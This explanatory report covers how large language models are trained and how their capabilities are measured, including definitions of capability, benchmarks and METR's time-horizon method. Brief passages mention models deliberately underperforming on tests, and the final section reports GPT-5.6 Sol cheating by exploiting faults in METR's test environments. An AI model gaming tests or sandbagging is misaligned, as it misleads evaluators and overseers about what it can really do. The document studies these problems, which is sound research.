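# What large AI models can do: open questions and the limits of the evidence

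## How large models are built, run and tested

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. The same program can answer a legal question, translate a letter or write working software, because each task can be written as text to continue. The leading publicly available models in late 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places both models at the top of the capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI maintains. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks but rates it poor at software engineering.

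Researchers disagree about what such models can do, and there are striking results on both sides. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by a team at Apple in June 2025, reported that the accuracy of "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer, collapsed on simple puzzles. Within weeks, reasoning models from Google and OpenAI had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counts this result among the major breakthroughs of 2025. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus compared the two findings and judged the science far from settled, even though an OpenAI model had by then solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

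The dispute involves several separate questions. What does it mean for a model to be able to do something, and how much can a test score establish about it? Does skill on familiar problems carry over to unfamiliar ones, and do models produce original results? Does later training add abilities, or does it bring out those already developed in earlier training? Tests may also miss abilities because the testers tried too little or the model underperformed on purpose. Researchers can look for further evidence in a model's written reasoning, its statements about itself and its internal workings, but they disagree about how far to trust each. Good test results also may not mean good results in ordinary work.

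### Why the design does not reveal the abilities

A reader can tell whether an ordinary program can sort a list by reading its code, because a programmer wrote the sorting instructions. A language model's code is much less informative. It describes a general-purpose calculation that passes text, in the form of numbers, through many layers of simple units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a "weight" or "parameter", and the model's output depends on these weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them without anyone setting them by hand.

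*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reduces the procedure to 200 lines of code, short enough to follow from end to end. The model has 4,192 parameters, and its training text is a list of about 32,000 first names. At each step, the program takes one name, such as "emma", and the model assigns a probability to every character that could come next, given the characters so far. The program then computes a "loss", −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the character that actually came next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Using calculus, the program finds which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and adjusts all 4,192 slightly in those directions.

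Each character is one of 27 possibilities, the 26 letters and a marker for the edge of a name. Blind guessing gives a loss of −log(1/27), or about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps the loss falls to roughly 2.37, which is as good as guessing among 11 equally likely characters. The model can now generate names such as "kamon" and "karia". Its parameters have come to reflect regularities that nobody wrote into the code, such as that names often begin with a consonant and that "q" and "u" go together, because doing so lowered the loss.

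The leading models work on the same principle but have hundreds of billions of parameters and train on far more than the spelling of names. Their training text from the internet includes sums, proofs, computer programs and arguments, and a network that can do some arithmetic will predict the end of a sum better than one that cannot. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, adds 36 and 59. Its developers had never given it a procedure for addition. The researchers found two calculations running in parallel, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit, which together give 95.

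That finding required special tools. Anthropic said the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. The company also wrote that it did not understand how its models do most of what they do. Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, "Inside the model, it's just a bunch of numbers."

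A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the intermediate values its units produce while processing a text, change with every input. In each layer of a modern model, an "attention" step first brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a second step then works on each position separately. Researchers who look inside a model for signs of an ability mostly study the activations these steps produce.

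### From text prediction to a reasoning model

Developers train large models in stages, and most of the leading companies disclose little about how. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, is a useful exception because its developers publish the data and code as well as the weights. The Apertus models are clearly weaker than the top-ranked models, but their training follows the same main stages.

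The first stage is pre-training, which is Karpathy's procedure on a vast scale. Large models work with tokens, which are numbered chunks of text from a fixed list. A common word such as "the" is a single token, while a rare word splits into several. The list for Apertus has 131,072 text entries. The first generation of Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The goal of pre-training is to maximise the sum of log P(token | all earlier tokens) across the training text, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out formally. For a leading model, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

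Pre-training produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Karpathy describes it as "a document completer, not a chatbot". Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with four more questions, because questions also appear in lists, as in exam papers.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same calculation to documents that are examples of good conversations, in which a suitable response follows an instruction. After this stage, the model routinely answers questions.

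In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model trains on text it generates itself. It writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one version, the scores reflect human preferences, usually as predicted by a second model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check sets the score. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, says the developers chose RLVR because every problem in the training set had an unambiguous check, so they didn't need a second model whose errors might overwhelm the training signal. For Apertus, the checker compares mathematical answers with known solutions, and computer code earns a reward only if it passes every test.

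The Mellum 2 developers used a variant of group relative policy optimisation, a common method. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the checker scores each one. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that beat the group's average and lowers it for the rest. In the basic form of the method, the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, because all the answers get the same score.

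These later stages can raise or lower test scores substantially, so a claim about what a model such as Apertus can do is incomplete unless it specifies the stage. On IFEval, a test of whether answers obey explicit constraints such as a word limit, the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 scored 80.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 85.8 after reinforcement learning. Its score rose to 89.6 after a further stage in which another model judged the answers and training favoured the better ones. But Xu and colleagues found that the same model's score for retrieving information from texts of 262,144 tokens fell from 54.8 to 8.3 after fine-tuning on texts of at most 16,384 tokens. Scores on short texts did not fall, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem. The developers added a round of training on long texts to repair the loss.

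Reasoning models are made by the same process. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A reasoning model is one that has learned to write such text at length before it answers, usually through training with a large share of reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The extra writing helps because a network does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Longer working therefore allows more calculation and lets the model use its earlier intermediate results.

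The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube", with the explanation that sugar looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. One riddle proves little, but larger comparisons also show the effect. In Apertus 1.5, the user can switch the thinking mode on or off without changing the weights, and switching it on raises the smaller version's mathematics results by up to 20 points.

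### Running a model with tools and a scaffold

Once trained, the model generates text one token at a time. The network assigns a probability to every token it can produce, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Unless the temperature is close to zero, the same prompt can produce a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in another.

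A model on its own can only write text, so developers surround it with software that gives it tools. Web search and code execution are examples of such tools. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, the software carries out the search or runs the code, then adds the result to the text for the model to continue from. The scaffold is all the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. An AI agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. People often use one name for both the model and the product, but GPT-5, for example, was a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access, filters and a chat window.

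How much a scaffold matters varies with the date and the task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, uses SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, to compare the strongest model of the day in a minimal scaffold with systems that used the best scaffold built by outside developers. In late 2024 the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, and the institute could not tell why. Scaffolds may have come to matter less, scores may have been approaching the maximum, or scaffold builders may not yet have caught up with the newest models.

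### One question, from prompt to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed prompt, scaffold (even if only a minimal one) and scoring rule. The prompt, scaffold and scoring rule can each change the result, even for a simple mathematics question. For example, a benchmark might store the question "Two fair dice are thrown. What is the probability that the total is at least 10?" with its answer, 1/6.

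First, the test software builds the prompt. It may add an instruction to reason step by step, a request to give the answer as a fraction in lowest terms, or a few solved examples. It also adds markers that show where the user's message begins and ends, and converts the whole text into tokens.

A reasoning model might then write that there are three ways to throw 10, two ways to throw 11 and one way to throw 12, which makes six outcomes out of 36. If the scaffold allows the model to run code, the model can instead write a short program that checks all 36 outcomes, and the question then tests programming as much as probability. The tester also limits the length of the output, and a model that reaches the limit before giving an answer scores zero, even if its working was correct up to that point.

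Next, the software has to find the answer in the model's output. For some benchmarks, it searches the text for the last number or a boxed expression. Xu and colleagues, who used a similar automatic check during training, had the model submit its final answer through a dedicated tool.

The scoring rule then compares this answer with the stored one. A rule that requires identical characters accepts "1/6" and rejects "6/36", though the two are equal. A rule that compares values accepts both, but somebody must decide whether 0.167 is close enough. Neither rule checks the working, so a lucky guess gets the same mark as a sound derivation.

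Because the model draws its tokens at random, one attempt is weak evidence. The UK AI Security Institute normally runs each task ten times per model. Suppose eight of the ten attempts at the dice question succeed. If the benchmark averages over attempts, the question contributes 0.8 to the total, but if a single success is enough, it contributes 1. The published score is the average over all the questions, often hundreds.

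Many tasks have no short answer to compare a model's response with. When the institute tests whether models can write instructions for laboratory experiments, another language model grades each set from 1 to 10, and a grade below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. To check these grades, the institute had some of the experiments tried in a real laboratory.

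## What it means to say that a model can do something

Eight correct answers in ten runs of the dice question are not enough to show whether a model can calculate probabilities. The model may have repeated an answer it memorised from its training text, and the two failures may have come from the limit on output length rather than from poor mathematics. Researchers can agree on every score and still disagree about what a model can do, because they mean different things by "can".

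In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that for a model to have a capability means, roughly, that it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model wants or intends anything.

### Reliable success when a model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin build their definition with an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A tester first has to decide what counts as doing this, such as correctly judging vases whose origin is known. For a model, the task might be to add two-digit numbers. Each pair is then a query, and the model succeeds if its output equals the sum.

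The tester also has to separate the model from the conditions of the test. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and weights, and treat the prompt, the temperature and the surrounding software as background conditions, like the lighting in the room where Kevin examines the vases. They see this boundary as largely a convention, but it means that fine-tuning produces a different model, because it changes the weights, while a new prompt does not.

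A single correct verdict could be luck, so Kevin has to succeed across a range of vases. To show why models must meet the same requirement, Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM could by chance give any answer that a real model gives, but nobody would credit it with the model's abilities.

A model may have a skill even if it fails on one unhelpful prompt, just as Kevin keeps his skill when the light is bad. This suggests that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin, who think most machine-learning researchers work with this definition, find it too generous. If the forgeries in a collection happened to be the worn vases, Kevin could reliably pick them out by their wear without being able to detect a forgery.

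They therefore add the condition about trying. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the queries whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was attempting the task.

To find out whether an output is an attempt at a task, the tester changes the input. The output should change with the relevant parts of the input and stay the same when only irrelevant parts change. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it will answer "58" when 23 becomes 24, and still "57" when "plus" replaces the symbol. A model instructed to reply "57" to everything fails the test because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. A model that always gives a sum one too high passes, so its wrong answers count as failed attempts to add.

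Testers who follow this procedure discard the outputs that are not attempts. If a model refuses 400 of 1,000 questions and answers 570 of the other 600 correctly, its raw score is 57%, but its success rate on the questions it attempts is 95%. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries, because little evidence remains.

The idea of trying faces several difficulties, most of which its proponents acknowledge. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the wording is a relevant change, so half of the test is unusable. A model's behaviour may also fit more than one explanation, in which case researchers would have to look inside the network. A harder problem arises if safety training works so well that no prompt can make a model attempt hate speech. The model may still be such that it would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to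 say that it can. Philosophers have long raised the same objection about people, with examples such as a dancer who becomes too nervous to dance whenever she tries. A possible repair is to require that the attempt be practically available, which for a language model means that it has a reasonable probability of occurring, but somebody then has to decide what probability is reasonable.

Whether a model "can" do something depends partly on how reliably it must succeed, and that threshold varies with what the speaker needs the model for. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful outputs, one success in any situation may be cause for concern. For a model that keeps a company's accounts, a 95% success rate may be too low.

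### Competence and performance

The distinction between having an ability and displaying it comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky introduced it in 1965 to separate what speakers know about their language (competence) from what they do on a given occasion (performance). A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses the distinction as a rule for comparing people with machines. Psychologists already apply it to infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Fair testing can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers tried to teach one,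 Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. For instance, image classifiers of the time confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The labels looked bizarre, but when experimenters made people choose from a short list of them, people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. Firestone still considered another case a failure after examining it. Nine image networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Those networks are now old, but the case shows that the distinction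 does not account for every failure.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to language models and name two errors. One, "auxiliary oversight", is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something unrelated may have caused it. They cite an experiment in which people beat language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

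The other error, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a model's competence because its method differs from ours. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations, a method not taught in schools. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by whether it is general and robust, which it can be without resembling the human one.

One worry is that a defender of a model could blame any failure on the conditions. Millière and Rathkopf's account limits this by requiring that the supposed obstacle be independent of the ability in question and that it actually lower performance, which an experimenter can check by removing it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the opposite worry, that researchers overlook human mistakes while demanding near-perfect scores from models. If errors count against models, human errors under matched conditions should count as well.

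### A grammar test that gives two answers

Performance can differ sharply between two tests of the same competence. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) measured this with 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the other differs only in an inflection, as in "the points system acts" and "the points system act".

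In the "direct" test, software calculates the probability that the model assigns to each sentence in a pair, without asking the model a question. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the other test, the prompt shows both sentences and asks which is grammatically correct, and the model must answer "1" or "2". Guessing would score 50% on either test. The table gives the results for the largest model tested in each of six families, after post-training (all training that follows pre-training), with every language weighted equally.

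| Model | Higher probability for the grammatical sentence (%) | Correct answer when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Average | 78.3 | 69.6 |

Llama 3 is level with Gemma 3 on grammar when judged by its probabilities, but its answers alone would suggest that it knows hardly any. The gap of 21.9 percentage points between the two measures suggests that Llama 3 has grammatical information that it fails to use when it has to answer a question in a set format. But Gemma 4 did better when asked, so probabilities are not always the better guide.

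Gemma 4 scored 85.6% on the direct test before post-training and more than nine points lower afterwards. Some of that drop could come from the format, because Chen and Jumelet tested the base models on plain text and the post-trained ones on sentences inside a chat template. The sentence pairs cover only agreement, such as between subject and verb, and the models had thinking mode switched off. The study therefore shows a gap in immediate judgements about one part of grammar, and longer reasoning might narrow it.

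### Propensity, knowledge and understanding

Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do in ordinary use. *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of them solved its problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything similar. When prompts explicitly requested examples of such solutions, the models supplied them in 80% to 87% of trials. The study was small, one person rated all the texts, and listing supernatural endings is easier than writing a story around one. Even so, it shows that the absence of a behaviour from ordinary output is weak evidence that a model can't produce it.

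Knowledge is information that a model has, and a capability usually requires more than knowledge. For example, Llama 3's answers to grammar questions depend on both its knowledge of the language and its ability to follow the instruction. Understanding is harder to define. Harding and Sharadin accept that their test cannot distinguish a grasp of meaning from mere sensitivity to which words occur together, if both would produce the same behaviour under all conditions. So two people can agree that a model can summarise a contract but disagree about whether it understands the contract.

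Reliability is part of the definition of capability, but how reliable a model must be depends on the job. A model that gets a single step right 90% of the time can plausibly do that step. If a job has ten such steps and the errors are independent, the model completes the job only about 35% of the time.

### Three hard cases

A lookup table could contain the answer to every item on a test. If the test is a sample of a wider task, the table fails on new items, so nobody has to credit it with the ability. But there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a table could hold all their sums. That table would pass the test for trying, because its output changes with the numbers and stays the same when only the wording changes.

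Millière and Rathkopf deny that a giant table of memorised sums would be competent at addition, because it could not handle new cases. Harding and Sharadin allow that someone who had memorised every Ming vase could fairly claim to detect forgeries. The two views are compatible if we state the range of problems. A table of all two-digit sums can add two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones. There are more than 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many for a network with hundreds of billions of weights to store, so reliable success at adding them would be strong evidence of a general method.

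A model that succeeds once in a million tries is unreliable, but whether that success is evidence of ability depends on how often chance would produce it. With Apertus's vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, UNIFORM would produce a particular one-token answer about eight times in a million, so a model that produces it once in a million is worse than random. UNIFORM would produce a particular 500-token proof less than once in 10^2500 tries, so a model that finds such a proof once in a million tries has learned a great deal. It might even be useful when combined with software that can recognise a correct proof, since a million tries would give it a 63% chance of at least one success. The ability then belongs to the combination of the model, the checker and the computing power needed for that many tries.

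Other models succeed only when the prompt includes a particular phrase. Adding "think step by step", for example, greatly improved the reasoning of earlier models. The phrase contains no information about the problem, so the skill must come from the model. On Harding and Sharadin's definition the model has the capability, because one suitable set of conditions is enough. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability as performance that stays well above a baseline on average, across many questions and prompts, and survives small changes in wording. If only one prompt in a hundred works, the model will probably not meet that standard, and the ability is only "latent", meaning that prompting can bring it out. Harding and Sharadin's definition suits an investigator looking for dangerous abilities, who needs to know about the one prompt that works, but the stricter definition is more useful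 to ordinary users, who may never find that prompt.

### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

Suppose one model starts to succeed at a task after training on a single example, and another only after ten thousand. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success does not directly show what the original could do. But they consider success after very little training indirect evidence that the ability was already there. Bringing out an existing ability, rather than teaching a new one, is called elicitation.

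*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why one example can have such a large effect. The answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". A model that can produce all three may only need to find out which one the user wants. If the model can already apply 1,024 rules and all are equally likely to be the right one, an example that eliminates all but one removes 10 bits of uncertainty without teaching the model a new rule.

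Teaching usually requires covering more material. If a task depends on 1,000 separate facts and each example shows one of them at random, showing every fact at least once takes about 7,500 examples on average. No single example could replace them, because it would contain no information about the other 999 facts.

Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of how much a model learns from its training examples that also helps on new ones. For each example, they take the model's loss just before it trains on that example and subtract the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum of these differences is the "excess description length":

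EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

Random labels give an expected total of zero, because nothing learned from them helps with new cases. In the theory, elicitation produces large gains from very little information, whereas in teaching, each further example often contributes more than the last for a period as the model nears full coverage of the facts. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to real models, found that when training elicited an ability rather than teaching it, a few bits of information in a single example could often produce much of a model's best performance.

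The number of examples is still an imperfect guide to whether training taught a model something new or elicited an existing ability. One example can teach a model a new telephone number, and a poor training method might need thousands of examples to bring out something the model could already do. Improvement on questions the examples don't cover is a better sign of elicitation. If a model trains on one translated sentence and then translates thousands of others, it cannot have learned the vocabulary from that sentence.

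Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, classify training by its effect on the behaviours a model can reach in practice, with a limited amount of sampling and search. They call training elicitation if it makes reachable behaviours more frequent, and creation if it makes new behaviours reachable. They point out that asking whether the model could already produce the right answer before training is too weak a test, because a language model gives nearly every text some probability above zero.

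Their formula shows how far reweighting alone can go. Let p be the probability of an answer before reinforcement learning, q its probability afterwards and R its reward. The constant β sets how strongly the training holds the model close to its starting point. For two answers a and b, the ideal result of training is:

log(q(a)/q(b)) = log(p(a)/p(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β

If answer a starts out a million times less likely than b, the first term on the right is about −13.8, and a reward advantage of 13.8β makes the two equally likely. A large gain can therefore come entirely from answers the model already produced, though very rarely. In practice, the rare answer has to appear during training before it can be rewarded.

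This makes the boundary between eliciting an ability and creating one depend on how many tries the model is allowed. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has about a 1% chance of success in ten tries and is almost certain to succeed in 10,000. If training makes it succeed routinely, that training counts as creating an ability when the budget is ten tries, but as eliciting one when the budget is 10,000. Some cases are still clear. Teaching a model an answer format elicits an ability, while teaching it facts that appear nowhere in its earlier training text creates one.

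### Disagreements that remain

Many disputes about what models can do arise because nobody has stated the conditions. Someone who thinks Llama 3 can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and someone who doubts it may be relying on different columns of the same table. They can settle the matter by specifying the prompt, tools, number of tries and computing budget, and the range of problems and success rate they require.

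Other disagreements are about the world and remain after all this is specified. Two researchers may accept the same score but disagree about whether the model used a general method or memorised material, and therefore about how it will handle new kinds of problems. They may also disagree about whether the model understands what it is doing, which its behaviour might never settle. Claims of inability are especially hard to establish. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show that a model has a capability. Testers can never try every prompt, tool and budget, so a claim that a model cannot do something also depends on how well they searched.

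## What a test score can and cannot establish

If a model gets 80 out of 100 on a test called "mathematical reasoning", that means the scoring software accepted 80 of its answers under one prompt, one scaffold and one set of limits. Readers usually want to conclude more, for example that the model can reason mathematically, or that it is better than a model that got 75. To conclude that it can reason, they need reason to think the questions measure reasoning, and to rank the two models they need an estimate of how much such scores vary by chance.

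### Construct validity and what undermines it

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, points out that a high score on a test with low construct validity can be misleading.

A test is less valid when its questions depend on more than the ability it is meant to measure. A mathematics word problem also tests reading, and a multiple-choice format rewards guessing. With four options per question, a model that can solve 60 of 100 problems and guesses the rest will score about 70.

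Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind, but has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100 test questions from websites in its training text. It will score about 68%, because it gets all of those 20 and 60% of the other 80. Test-makers can guard against this by keeping questions secret or writing new ones after the model's training ends. They can also compare a model's results on published and unpublished questions.

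Any test covers only a sample of the tasks that require an ability, and the sample may be narrow. Test-makers favour problems that software can mark, so a mathematics benchmark may consist entirely of problems whose answer is a single number. A high score on it is weak evidence that a model can find a gap in a long proof.

Scoring errors also limit what a test score can establish. If five of a test's 100 stored answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores 95, and a model that scores 100 has probably seen the stored answers. Such errors are common even in carefully made tests. In January 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, revised its set of 170 software tasks. It removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to exploit, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*.

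### Sampling error and saturation

Even a valid test gives a slightly different score with a different sample of questions. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a share p of correct answers on n independent questions, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving that margin requires four times as many questions.

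The margin of error for the difference between two models' scores is wider than for either score alone. If each model answers its own set of 100 questions and both score around 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 5.7 points, so a lead of six points could easily be luck. Giving both models the same questions helps. Suppose one model solves six questions that the other misses, and they agree on the remaining 94. If neither were really better, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance that all six disagreements favoured the same model.

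Repeated runs reduce only part of the error. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on each mixed task were one half, a test with 100 tasks from this range would have a standard error of 5 points with a single run per task. With unlimited runs it would still be about 4 points, because the choice of tasks causes most of the variation.

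As models improve, a test eventually reaches saturation, meaning that scores are so high they no longer distinguish between models. The formula above gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. A model that fails 3% of the time would still answer 100 questions without a mistake in about one test out of 20. When the leading models all score 97% or 98%, the questions they miss may be the faulty ones.

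### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is meant to put models of very different strength on one scale with an understandable unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, roughly the time a person needs to look up a fact with a search engine. The newsletter Understanding AI gives an example of a much longer task, which involves writing custom graphics-chip code for software that handles trades and takes human programmers about eight hours.

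Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 228 tasks, all in or closely related to software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They come with complete instructions and an automatic check of the result.

METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them, typically with about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, METR relies on an expert's estimate. The problem is worst among the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

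Next, the model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting procedure chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. When t equals h, the formula predicts a 50% success rate, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with h = 4 hours and β = 1, the predicted success rate is 80% on one-hour tasks, 33% on eight-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks.

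A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon covers only technical work with a clear criterion of success, not everything a person can do in four hours. METR compares its human times with the speed of a new employee or a freelance contractor, since someone who already knows a project would finish sooner. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

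### How firmly the data fix the number

The choice of tasks matters most. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither model had changed. METR's confidence intervals allow for this by resampling. The software randomly selects families of similar tasks, then tasks within them and attempts at each task, and recalculates the horizon. It repeats this many times and bases the interval on the spread of the results. It has to start with families because the 228 tasks fall into only 79 of them, and a model that solves one task in a family will often solve the others.

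The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve, and a better performance can sometimes lower it. In a check of its own method, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed. The estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task. Using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

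METR also looked for signs of contamination by leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks. Most models' time horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few public tasks in machine-learning research caused nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can move the result.

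Errors in the human times could make the estimated time horizons too high or too low. METR calculates that 80% of the expert estimates lie within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks listed as longest are probably ranked that high partly because someone overestimated them. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that horizons rose by 28 to 47% after accounting for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's averages leave out.

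The growth rate of horizons is better established than the individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change it. Using stronger programmers for the harder tasks could cause such an error, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done so.

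Even if the numbers are right, the time a task takes humans may not be a valid measure of its difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

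By early 2026 the suite was also close to saturation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the estimate literally but still concluded that her January forecasts had been too conservative. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

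### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

A model can pass a test without doing the task. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task rules out. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

A test result can depend heavily on how the tester counts attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester drops those attempts. The choice of how to count cheating had a very large effect on the time horizon measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

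| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
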